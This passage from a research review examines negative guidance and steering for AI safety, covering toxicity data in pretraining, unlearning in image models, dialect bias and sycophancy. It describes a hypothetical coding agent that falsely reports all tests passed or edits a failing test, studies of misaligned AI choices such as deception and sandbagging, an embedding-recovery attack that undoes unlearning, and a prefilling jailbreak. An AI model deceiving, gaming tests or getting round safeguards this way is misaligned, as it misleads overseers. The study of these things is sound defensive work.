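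where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for addressing the reader as "you". Moving the activity 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from "you". With an overlap of 0.2, it moves only 2. The toxic anti-expert, which had learned online commenters' habits along with their insults, caused a similar problem when a decoder subtracted it.

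The researchers tested the idea in a toy model, a network with four dimensions and 12 artificial patterns to learn. Twelve directions in four dimensions must have an average entanglement of at least 0.43, and the trained networks' typical value was around 0.8. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others. Its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples, then approached the average for the rest. On this account, toxicity is rare in clean training text, so it becomes badly tangled with other concepts.

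The evidence from Olmo-1B is more modest. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to recognise toxic text. Average accuracy was roughly 0.7 to 1.2 points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more for steering. Of the 50 tokens closest to each model's most accurate toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic for the 4chan model and 6 for the clean model.

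These tests show that the model recognised toxicity better, but they do not measure its entanglement. If lower entanglement were the only difference, steering at a given strength should have damaged the 4chan model less, but it did more damage. Perhaps the selected heads had a stronger influence on that model's writing, so the same setting changed more. The toy experiment also does not predict the rise in steered toxicity beyond 10%. Past a certain point, extra 4chan text may hardly improve the model's distinction between toxic and non-toxic text but keep making the unsteered model more toxic, so steering has more toxicity to remove.

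### Negative prompts on models that have unlearned

Research on image generation approached the question by removing knowledge from the model. Developers can retrain an image model to "unlearn" a concept, and they can also use negative prompts during generation. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) asked whether combining the two gives more protection than either alone. They measured the production of nude and violent images.

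One experiment used four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, each retrained to a different degree to avoid unsafe images. It added Safe Latent Diffusion, a relative of classifier-free guidance (CFG), to each version. At each step, this method calculates how an unsafe description such as "Nudity" would change the image and pushes the image the other way. If retraining has taught the model to ignore the description, the method has no change to reverse.

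The researchers then looked for an input that the unlearned model would still respond to. Using 77 unsafe images for nudity and 150 for violence, they kept the model fixed and adjusted an artificial word until it made the model reproduce such images. A word enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding, so the search can find an embedding that matches no real word. The search took about 15 minutes per model. They used the recovered embedding in place of the negative prompt.

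The table shows the percentage of test prompts that produced an image a classifier judged safe.

| Degree of unlearning | Nudity: unlearning alone | With negative prompt | With recovered embedding | Violence: unlearning alone | With negative prompt | With recovered embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Strong | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
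| Light | 71.6 | 71.6 | 99.0 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Lightest | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For nudity, the negative prompt added almost nothing, even on the lightly unlearned models, which had plenty of room to improve. On one of them, the recovered embedding raised the share of safe outputs from 71.6% to 99.0%. A second method, SAFREE, which adjusts the user's prompt, made two of the four models worse on nudity when it relied on ordinary negative prompts.

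The results for violence also fit the theory. The negative prompt helped less as the model unlearned more, because there was less to steer away from. It raised the safe share by 39 points on the most lightly unlearned version, 15 on the next and 2 on the one after, and lowered it by 5 on the most strongly unlearned version. But Shin and colleagues give no figures for negative prompts on the original model, so the study does not show how much less effective the prompts became against nudity.

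Restoring the steering made the images less similar to the original model's. In the version where the safe share for nudity reached 99.0%, similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since a safe image has to differ from an unsafe original.

The retrained models still contained the concept but no longer responded to its usual names. An embedding recovered from one version worked as a negative prompt on the other three, and still made the original Stable Diffusion produce an unsafe image. Other researchers had invented the recovery technique as an attack. The same embedding can therefore be used to steer a model away from the concept or to elicit it.

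### What carries over to text

Steering in both language models and image models relies on the step that failed, which is the comparison with a prediction made under an unwanted condition. If training had taught a language model to ignore the word "deceptive", a description containing it would leave the probability of "perfect" in the gearbox example at 0.20, so there would be no difference to subtract. Refusal training could cause another problem, as it may have for ROSE on Llama 3.1.

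A similar repair should also be possible for language models. A developer could keep the model fixed and train an embedding that makes it continue text in the manner of a set of bad examples. The embedding would act as a misbehaviour tag added after training, and it would not depend on the model following a description of the behaviour. It is unclear whether this would work as well as it did on images, because an image model refines the whole picture over many steps, while a language model normally can't revise a token once it has generated it.

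The image study is weaker evidence about models that have never seen the bad material. Stable Diffusion had learned about nudity and violence before its developers tried to remove them, so the search could find representations of them. A language model trained only on carefully filtered text might have no such representations.

### Models that have seen only safe text

Maini and colleagues tried that kind of filtering in one of the tests behind SafeLM, training a model only on text with a harm score of 0. After the same instruction tuning and mathematics training as the other models, it fulfilled 43.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained on unfiltered text fulfilled 38.8%. They conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them.

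That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the result. The harm labels were so broad that keeping only the lowest-scoring text also removed much harmless text and made the rest less varied. The difference was 5 points. The experiment also didn't use steering, so it measures how well refusals last rather than how well a decoder can avoid a behaviour. Adding the rewritten harmful text had the opposite effect, which suggests that a model can learn something useful about harm from text that discusses it responsibly, without imitating raw examples.

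An older study by Schick and colleagues does involve steering. It applied self-debiasing to three models that fill in missing words: two sizes of Google's BERT, and RoBERTa, which is about as large as the larger BERT. The study measured social stereotypes using pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. A model with no preference would favour the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time.

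| Model | Stereotyped sentence preferred | With self-debiasing | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.5% | 56.8% | 3.7 |
| BERT-large | 59.7% | 56.4% | 3.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 65.5% | 58.8% | 6.7 |

RoBERTa gained the most. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, while RoBERTa's training data also included a large collection of web pages, which probably contained much more biased text. Schick and colleagues suggest that this exposure helped RoBERTa recognise bias and therefore avoid it.

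But RoBERTa also started out more biased. Self-debiasing removed 43% of its excess over the ideal score of 50% and about 35% of each BERT model's, a much smaller difference than in the raw figures. RoBERTa still ended up more biased than either BERT model. Its score for race fell from 64.2% to 52.3%, but its score for nationality barely changed and its score for sexual orientation got worse. Exposure may have made the steering more effective here, but not by enough to offset the bias it introduced.

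### Text about misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* provides the strongest evidence against keeping bad text in the training data, and it is also the study that comes closest to testing deception. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models answered questions about what an AI system should do, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The topics included deception, power-seeking and deliberately underperforming on tests. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate of misaligned choices, and adding documents about misaligned AI raised it.

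Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect. They made up about 1% of the training text and cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Many of them covered the same situations as the test questions, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions from a textbook for which the researchers had written no documents. Documents about misaligned AI left the rate on those textbook questions at 40%.

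These figures are all for base models, before any training as assistants. The results changed after post-training, which was fine-tuning on good examples and then DPO. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the main set of questions.

| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
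| Misaligned AI added in the last 50 billion or so tokens | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned AI added in a final 1 billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Discussion of AI removed, aligned AI added throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 |

The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout training started out worse than the unfiltered model but finished better. It also finished slightly better than the model trained with the discussion of AI removed, and the same happened on the textbook questions. This resembles the result of applying DPO to Olmo-1B after training it on 4chan data, and the paper suggests the same explanation, that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

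One reason for caution is that the researchers trained each model only once. The model with misaligned text throughout also became less misaligned early in the last main stage of training, although the proportion of bad documents had not changed, and they could not explain why. Post-training also does not show how well a decoder could steer the model. The nearest test was a system prompt asking for a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", but it did not show which model was easier to steer, because the answer depended on the baseline. Compared with no system prompt, it lowered misaligned choices by 6.0 points in the model with misaligned text throughout and 1.4 points in the unfiltered model. Compared with a prompt that said only "You are an AI assistant", the falls were 5.9 and 7.5 points.

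### How much bad text, and with what labels?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Training on bad text made the unsteered model worse in both the Olmo-1B experiments and *Alignment Pretraining*. It helped only after steering or later training made use of the distinction the text had taught the model. A developer who plans to use the base model without either step should therefore expect bad text only to make it worse.

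The two filtering results also concern different abilities. Removing discussion of AI from the training data made models choose fewer misaligned actions, while training only on the safest text made a model comply with more harmful requests. To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognise that it is harmful. Choosing an action for "an AI" depends more on how the model predicts an AI would behave, and a model trained on little text about AI may have no strong prediction. The model trained without AI discussion gave answers closer to chance on personality questions, which made it look worse than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism, though this more likely reflects a lack of knowledge than malice.

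The amount of bad text matters, but no single percentage will suit every model. The 1% share in *Alignment Pretraining* was about 5.5 billion tokens, more than the roughly 2 billion in the 10% share that worked best for Olmo-1B. C4 had also started with very little toxic text, while the unfiltered web text already contained a good deal about dangerous AI. Li and colleagues expect developers to find the right amount by experiment. If their toy model is a guide, the gains should shrink once the behaviour is about as common as other things the model has to represent.

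The timing of the data may matter more than the amount. In *Alignment Pretraining*, 500 million tokens about misaligned AI at the end of training did far more harm than 5.5 billion spread throughout, and post-training did not repair the damage. Late additions seem to change what the model does by default without giving the same advantage later. This is a problem for a developer who wants to teach an existing model a bad mode with little extra training, unless a tag confines the effect.

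Labels should in principle prevent much of the harm from extra bad examples. In the gearbox example, suppose extra deceptive advertisements raise the weight on deception in untagged text from 0.2 to 0.3. The probability of "perfect" then rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If every deceptive message carries a bad tag and every honest one a good tag, the probability of "perfect" after a good tag stays at 0.1, however many deceptive messages the model has read. The extra examples would then teach the model more about deception without making it more deceptive in normal use.

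Only part of this question has been tested. Li and colleagues also trained models with two earlier labelling methods. MEDA attaches a toxicity score to each sentence, and INST puts a phrase such as "This is a toxic post" in front. At test time they gave the models the label for harmless text. Toxicity on Toxigen fell from the clean model's 41.4 to 22.0 with MEDA and 19.0 with INST, but on RealToxicityPrompts it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with MEDA and 30.1 with INST. The researchers apparently labelled the clean text, which contained little toxicity. They report no model trained on labelled 4chan text, and they used the labels only to request harmless text, not to subtract the toxic prediction.

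The aligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining* label misbehaviour in another way. They often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it, so the model reads about the action together with a judgement on it. That may be enough for a warning signal or a probe, but it may not be enough for subtraction, because a model that has only read about lies may still be poor at predicting what a liar would write.

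## What does negative guidance damage, and can its strength be adapted?

Negative guidance with a fixed strength penalises a word according to how much it raises the probability of tagged behaviour, regardless of how likely that behaviour was to begin with. Suppose a model is writing a workshop manual that has a 0.1% chance of being deceptive, and the word "perfect" triples that chance to 0.3%. At a guidance strength of 1, the decoder divides the word's probability by 3, even though deception remains very unlikely. It would apply the same penalty in a suspicious advertisement if the word also tripled the chance of deception there.

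The decoder also steers away from anything else that distinguishes tagged text, including its topics, dialect and style, as happened with the toxic anti-expert. Adapting the strength to the context can protect harmless text, but it can't correct labels that mark a dialect or a topic instead of a behaviour.

### Excluding only the tagged text

The ordinary prediction is a weighted average of what the model would write in tagged text and in all other text:

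$$p(w \mid x) = p(b \mid x)\,p(w \mid x,b) + \big(1-p(b \mid x)\big)\,p(w \mid x,\text{not } b)$$

Solving for the last term gives the prediction with the tagged text taken out:

$$p(w \mid x,\text{not } b) = \frac{p(w \mid x) - p(b \mid x)\,p(w \mid x,b)}{1 - p(b \mid x)}$$

In the gearbox example, this is (0.20 − 0.2 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.10, the probability of "perfect" in honest text. The decoder needs the same two predictions that subtraction uses, plus the probability $p(b \mid x)$ that the text so far is of the tagged kind.

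The likelihood that the context is tagged text makes a large difference. In the earlier four-token example, the tag raised token B from 30% to 70%. Exact exclusion lowers B to about 26% if the context is 10% likely to be tagged text, and to about 3% if it is 40% likely. Subtraction at α = 1 gives 4.6% in both cases, which matches exact exclusion only when the likelihood is about 39%.

Exclusion also raises a rare token's probability by a factor of at most $1/(1-p(b \mid x))$. Even in the 40% case, token D rises only from 0.1% to 0.17%, so exclusion doesn't need a plausibility cut-off.

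The predicted probability of a tag could be used to estimate $p(b \mid x)$. SafeLM's tag appears at about 5% of positions in unsafe text, so a tag probability of 0.5% would correspond to the 10% case and 2% to the 40% case. Alternatively, the decoder could start with an estimate and use Bayes' theorem to update it after each token, multiplying it by the ratio of that token's probability under the tagged prediction to its probability under the ordinary one. If these estimates are right, choosing one token at a time also gives the right distribution over whole texts, unlike step-by-step subtraction.

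Errors in the estimates matter most when the context is almost certainly tagged. If the tag's probability is 95%, the formula divides by 0.05, so an error of 1 percentage point in the tagged prediction shifts the result by 19 points. The estimates can also be inconsistent with each other. With $p(b \mid x)$ at 50%, the formula gives B a probability of −10%, which the decoder would have to replace with zero. If later training lowers the tag's probability in all contexts, as training on mathematics may have done to SafeLM, the correction becomes too weak.

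If every sentence in training carries either a good tag or a bad one, the prediction with bad text excluded is the same as the prediction under the good tag. Korbak and colleagues' method gets this result more simply, with one prediction per token. Exclusion is therefore most useful when a developer has tagged only the bad text, or when the good tag works poorly.

### Adapting the strength in image models

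An image model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, and a negative prompt pushes each step away from an unwanted subject. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, argue that a fixed strength gets this the wrong way round, because the push can be strongest when the image is already far from the unwanted subject. They make the strength depend on the probability that the unwanted subject is emerging:

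$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_0\,\frac{p(b \mid x)}{1-p(b \mid x)}$$

The strength is close to zero when that probability is 1%, and nine times $\alpha_0$ when it is 90%. This formula for the strength follows from exact exclusion when each step changes the image only slightly. Choosing a token is a larger change, so the formula is less accurate for text. In the four-token example, it works well at 10%, but at 40% it leaves B at 11% instead of 3% and raises D to nearly 7%. A text decoder would do better to use the exclusion formula directly.

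Koulischer and colleagues estimate the probability by updating it at every step, according to whether the ordinary prediction or the unwanted one better matches the emerging image. In an artificial one-dimensional problem where the exact probability was known, their method reproduced the intended distribution, while ordinary negative prompting failed badly. They warn against reading too much into this result, since negative prompts often work well on real images.

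They then removed one class at a time from two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR10. A second model, trained only on the unwanted class, supplied the prediction to avoid. For all four classes they removed from CIFAR10, at settings that almost eliminated the unwanted class, their method preserved image quality and the balance of the other classes better than negative prompting or Safe Latent Diffusion did.

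In a smaller test with Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers asked for an English breakfast, which usually includes an egg, and used either "egg" or an unrelated skyline as the negative prompt. With "egg", both ordinary negative prompting and the adaptive method removed the egg. With the skyline, there was nothing to avoid, but ordinary negative prompting still altered the picture, including a teacup, while the adaptive method left it almost unchanged. The researchers tested only five prompts, chose the settings for each by hand, and did not use a classifier to check that the unwanted objects were gone.

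*SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network that uses the user's prompt to set the direction of guidance. For a harmless prompt, the network leaves classifier-free guidance (CFG) unchanged, so the image moves towards the request. For a harmful one, it changes the prediction used for comparison so that guidance moves the image away from the request. Training requires examples of both kinds of prompt.

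The table compares results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns of figures show how often automatic detectors found unwanted content in images generated from harmful prompts. The last column shows FID, which measures how much images generated from harmless prompts differ statistically from real ones. Lower FID is better.

| Method | Nudity | Illegal content | Violence | FID, harmless prompts |
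|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CFG | 61% | 36% | 46% | 14.16 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weakest setting | 23% | 25% | 36% | 15.89 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 6% | 6% | 14% | 21.03 |
| SafeCFG | 4% | 10% | 14% | 14.60 |

SafeCFG was about as safe as the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion and damaged harmless images much less. But some of its training prompts came from the same collection as the safety tests, so it may do worse on unfamiliar requests. When Pan and colleagues used SafeCFG to remove the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, it also changed images in other artists' styles, and did so more than the four rival methods. It scored 0.34 on a measure of visual difference, while the rivals scored 0.18 to 0.23.

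Guidance techniques that improve generated images may not work in other media. Zheng and Maleki (2025), in *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, tried several of them on a speech model, including schedules that vary the strength over time, and none improved it. Their own technique made the model's English speech sound more like the target speaker, but not its Mandarin speech.

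### Intervening only at risky steps in text

Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, are the closest text equivalent of image models. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, used reinforcement learning to train a controller that chooses the guidance strength at each step. On three tasks that required text with specified properties, the controller balanced control and quality better than any fixed strength they tried. The best schedule differed between tasks, so one that suits one kind of behaviour may not suit another.

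One simple approach for models that write one token at a time is to adapt the strength to the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) does this for models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. It multiplies a maximum strength by one minus the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The decoder uses 80% of the maximum when those probabilities are 50% and 30%, but only 7% when they are 95% and 2%. This uncertainty is a poor substitute for the probability of misbehaviour because, like the plausibility cut-off, it protects obvious word endings from the guidance but also protects any lie that the model is confident about.

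Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, tried to detect risk more directly. They add a small safety expert, a model of about one billion parameters trained to respond safely, to a larger chat model. Before writing, the chat model rates the user's prompt for risk, and the rating sets the strength of any intervention at either 0.1 or 0.9. During writing, the decoder measures how much the two models disagree about each token:

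$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w \big|p_{\text{main}}(w)-p_{\text{expert}}(w)\big|$$

It adds this number to a running total that partly fades at each step. When the total reaches a threshold, the decoder moves the main model's probabilities towards the expert's for one token and resets the total. Suppose half the total fades at each step and the threshold is 0.75. Disagreements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 produce totals of 0.3, 0.65 and 0.925, so the decoder intervenes at the third token. The "neuron" in the title is this running total, which imitates how a nerve cell builds up charge before it fires.

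The method needs no labelled mode because it mixes in a good prediction and subtracts nothing. It is relevant here because its gate controls when it intervenes. The table compares it with SafeDecoding, an earlier method that uses a safety expert at a fixed strength. The attacker writes the first ten tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The last three columns show accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

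| Model | Attack success: no defence | SafeDecoding | Gated | Mathematics: no defence | SafeDecoding | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66.7 | 65.8 | 4.9 | 21.5 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 52.4 | 3.3 | 81.5 | 68.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 | 11.8 | 0.9 | 93.2 | 82.3 | 93.3 |

The gated method kept most of the models' mathematical ability and resisted this attack far better. When Shen and colleagues removed the risk rating and tried several fixed strengths, none gave both high safety and good performance on harmless tasks.

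The claim that the method does not increase false refusals is harder to accept. On harmless requests that look harmful, the score for answering properly fell from 79.2% to 65.0% on Vicuna, from 22.0% to 16.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 60.0% to 45.1% on Qwen3. One reason may be that disagreement is an imprecise signal, since a one-billion-parameter model will often disagree with a larger one because it is less capable. A predicted misbehaviour tag would avoid that problem, because it comes from the main model and concerns the misbehaviour directly.

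### Damage to dialects and topics

The clearest evidence of side effects in text comes from two 2021 studies of toxicity. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues) tested four methods on a medium-sized GPT-2. Three steered or filtered the model's output, including GeDi, which guides one model with another trained on labelled text. The fourth trained GPT-2 further on harmless comments.

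They measured how well the models predicted harmless tweets in African-American English, equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activity using a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minorities.

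Stronger steering widened the gap between the dialects. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting in this test, the ratio was almost 400. GeDi raises a probability to a power, so a slight bias against a word grows exponentially as the power increases. Subtraction also uses a power, so the same could happen as α rises.

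Xu and colleagues also found this difference in human ratings. They gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations of African-American English were worse in fluency, style and relevance to the topic. The methods had learned from online comments rather than tweets, which may explain part of the general loss of quality.

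The researchers trace the bias to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake harmless sentences for toxic ones, and many genuinely toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A model trained on such labels associates toxicity with the dialect and the groups' names. Xu and colleagues expected models with control codes, such as CTRL, to have similar biases, and the same reasoning applies to misbehaviour tags.

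Exact exclusion would not solve this problem. If biased labels lead the model to treat a harmless message in African-American English as 40% likely to be toxic, the decoder will apply the strong correction for that probability. An adaptive rule could then concentrate the damage on people whose language is mislabelled.

Later work found dialect bias at other stages of development, though none of these studies tested negative guidance:

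- **Training text.** *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that quality filters remove African-American English disproportionately, and that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.
- **Preference training.** Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score answers during safety training. These were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences in African-American English and often scored it lower.
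- **Finished chat models.** In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred to continue African-American English in the standard dialect. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the bias most strongly.

Safety training does not always make such differences worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on questions in African-American English. The uncensored model was about as accurate, but its explanations were simpler, with readability scores 11% higher. Since the models already tended to simplify their explanations for this dialect, removing the safeguards widened the disparity.

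### The limits of toxicity scores

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether people find text less toxic when a toxicity classifier gives it a lower score. Using a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, they tried removing toxic documents from the training text, filtering the model's output, and steering with PPLM. Perspective API scored the results, and at least three people rated each sample.

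Human raters judged that all the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong intervention, they found most of the samples that the classifier still scored above 0.75 harmless. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Beyond a certain point, lower scores may therefore mean only that the model writes less about certain groups. This also limits what very low Perspective scores can show in the later experiments with 4chan data.

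Filtering the training text also damaged the model. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. The filtered model lost more accuracy on text about women than on text about men, and more on African-American than on White-Aligned English. A toxicity classifier built on the model's internal activity also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. This supports the idea that some exposure to toxic text helps a model recognise it, though the drop was small.

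The filtered model generated 25 outputs for each tweet it was given as a prompt. The classifier labelled at least one output as toxic for 22% of tweets in African-American English and 14% of tweets in White-Aligned English. Human raters, however, found similarly low toxicity for both dialects, although they judged only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

Welbl and colleagues also show that a model can be seriously damaged and still have a good average prediction score. For example, a filter that rejects every text mentioning an actress, but accepts half of all texts, can raise the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most $\ln 2/n$ per token for a text of $n$ tokens. For a 100-token text, that is 0.007, which would be easy to overlook. Developers therefore need to test particular topics and dialects.

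### Can the model still warn people?

Dearnaley proposed tagging only the act itself, so that a model kept from bad text could still warn about it. This is a good solution if the decoder only bans the tag and the labels are accurate. Subtraction with a fixed strength can still suppress words in warnings, because warnings share much of their vocabulary with the things they warn about. Suppose a bank's advice begins "Never tell anyone your", and the model gives "password" a probability of 20% ordinarily and 40% under a tag for scams. At α = 1, the decoder halves the word's probability before rescaling, even though no warning in the training text carried the tag. Exact exclusion would lower it only from 20% to 19.8% if the model judged the advice 1% likely to be a scam.

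Accurate labels are also hard to get. A classifier can easily label text offensive just because it mentions a certain subject, as with the outputs containing "gay". Xu and colleagues describe a case in a released product, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Broad labels, like those Maini and colleagues chose to avoid missing harmful text, would make such mistakes more likely.

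Fiction is a problem for adaptive guidance even when the labels are accurate. When a villain is about to lie, the probability of deceptive text is high, so an adaptive decoder would steer away from deception most strongly where the lie belongs in the story. The developer would have to leave fictional lies untagged or turn the guidance down for fiction, and users could exploit either choice by presenting a request as a story.

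### The computing cost

A method that adapts its strength can still need a second prediction. Shen and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also used a small safety expert. On 50 prompts, their method cut the time spent on intervention from 31.6 to 5.5 seconds, but raised overall speed only from 17.0 to 17.8 tokens per second. The expert still has to run at every token, because the gate depends on how the expert's predictions differ from the main model's.

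A predicted tag could save most of the compute needed for a second prediction. The ordinary prediction already includes the tag's probability, so the decoder could make the tagged prediction only when that probability passed a threshold. This would save the most compute with a tag like SafeLM's, which does not have to come at the start of the text.

The threshold would have to be low, because a decoder that skipped the second prediction would fail to suppress an insult that came without warning. If the context is 1% likely to be tagged, exclusion barely changes token B, which falls from 30% to 29.6%. But if the tag raised the probability of an insult from 0.1% to 9%, exclusion would cut the original 0.1% by about 90%.

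The choice of signal also matters. Some image researchers proposed saving computation by stopping guidance once the model's predictions with and without the prompt become similar. *How Much To Guide* (2025) found that in several models these predictions are very similar from the start, so this rule would often end guidance after one or two steps.

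## Does it work for deception and other misalignment, or only for offensive words?

Offensive language is probably the easiest behaviour to steer away from token by token, because a single word often makes a text offensive. A tag for insults makes particular insults many times more likely, so a decoder can detect them immediately by comparing two predictions. A lie or a gamed test can consist entirely of words that also appear in honest text. Researchers have tested subtraction on sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. For broader misalignment and gamed tests, the nearest evidence comes from steering a model's internal activity.

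### Misbehaviour made of ordinary words

Suppose a coding agent runs 12 tests on a payroll program, and the log shows that test 12 failed, but the agent reports, "All 12 tests passed." A list of banned words can't catch this lie, because none of its words are suspicious and the same sentence would be true if every test had passed.

Subtraction could still work against deception, because both of its predictions depend on the log. Suppose the log shows that test 12 failed. The agent has written "Test 12", and the model gives "passed" a probability of 30% and "failed" 70%. Under a deception tag, it gives "passed" 90% and "failed" 10%. At a guidance strength of 1, the decoder lowers "passed" from 30% to 2%. This works only if the model, when given the tag, uses the log and contradicts it. If the model had learned the tag from dishonest advertisements and picked up little beyond their typical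 phrases, adding the tag might hardly change its prediction here.

The agent could also cheat earlier, by editing test 12 to accept the wrong answer and running the tests again. All 12 would then pass, and the report would be literally true. To prevent this, the decoder would have to act when the agent chose which file to edit. The file's name is an ordinary token, and agents often have good reasons to edit test files. The tag would have to make that name more likely in this situation, before the agent had done anything wrong.

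Evidence of deception is sometimes spread over a whole text. Suppose each of the 200 tokens in a misleading report is 1.02 times as probable under the tag as without it. The whole report is then $1.02^{200}$, or about 52, times as probable under the tag, although no single token stands out. If the decoder draws tokens at random, the small penalties add up, and at α = 1 it becomes at least 52 times less likely to write that exact report. If it always picks the most probable token, a 2% penalty matters only when the top two tokens are almost equally probable. The penalty also has no effect wherever only one token passes the plausibility cut-off. Slight differences in tone would add up in the same way as slight signs of deceit, so the decoder could end up steering away from the tone.

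### Subtraction against sycophancy

Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, asked six open chat models whether film and Yelp reviews were positive or negative. They then misled the models by either adding a false hint, such as "I'm pretty sure it's positive", or citing invented details from the review.

To counter this, they had the model rewrite the question in neutral terms. The decoder then applied the subtraction formula with α = 1 and a plausibility cut-off of 0.2, starting from the prediction for the neutral question and steering away from the prediction for the misleading one. The table shows some of the results as percentages of reviews classified correctly.

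| Model | Reviews | Misleading material | Original question | Misleading question | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Film | False hint | 93.3 | 36.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yelp | Invented details | 97.3 | 57.1 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Film | Invented details | 94.4 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Film | Invented details | 94.9 | 87.3 | 85.6 |

Subtraction seems to account for little of the improvement. Shangguan and colleagues tested the neutral question by itself in only one setting, Llama 2 7B on Yelp reviews with invented details. There, rewriting alone raised accuracy from 57.1% to 75.6%. Subtraction added another 1.1 points, which could be chance with 2,000 reviews.

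Even that small gain might come from the cut-off. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, applying the cut-off without subtraction makes sampled answers more like those of a decoder that always picks the most likely token. A fair test of subtraction therefore needs a comparison with the cut-off alone, which the sycophancy study does not report.

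The test also favoured subtraction because every hint was false, so moving away from the user's view was always right. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 60% for the neutral question, and a user correctly says that the review is positive. If this hint raises the probability to 90%, subtraction at α = 1 lowers it to 20%, and the model will probably contradict the user. A decoder that subtracts the effect of a user's opinion needs some way of detecting whether the opinion is well founded.

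The same problem complicates the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers put a wrong answer in front of each question, which lowered Mistral 7B's score from 52.1% to 40.1%. Subtraction raised it to 57.5%, above its original score. One likely reason is that the subtracted prompt contains a wrong answer, which helps the model rule that answer out. Like the TruthfulQA results of Bi and colleagues, these scores are only weak evidence about deception.

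Less specific contrasts did not help. On the Yelp reviews with invented details, contrasting the layers of Llama 2 7B with each other left accuracy at 57.0%, and contrasting the model with a 13-billion-parameter one lowered it to 51.8%.

A good prompt may work better than any of these methods. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far leading questions shifted six models' agreement one way or the other. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the question suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence. Simpler prompts failed in the Yelp test, where asking Llama 2 7B to think twice lowered its accuracy from 57.1% to 48.3%.

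### A misaligned character inside the model

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This suggests that models have a general mode of misbehaviour, which a broad misbehaviour tag would need to capture.

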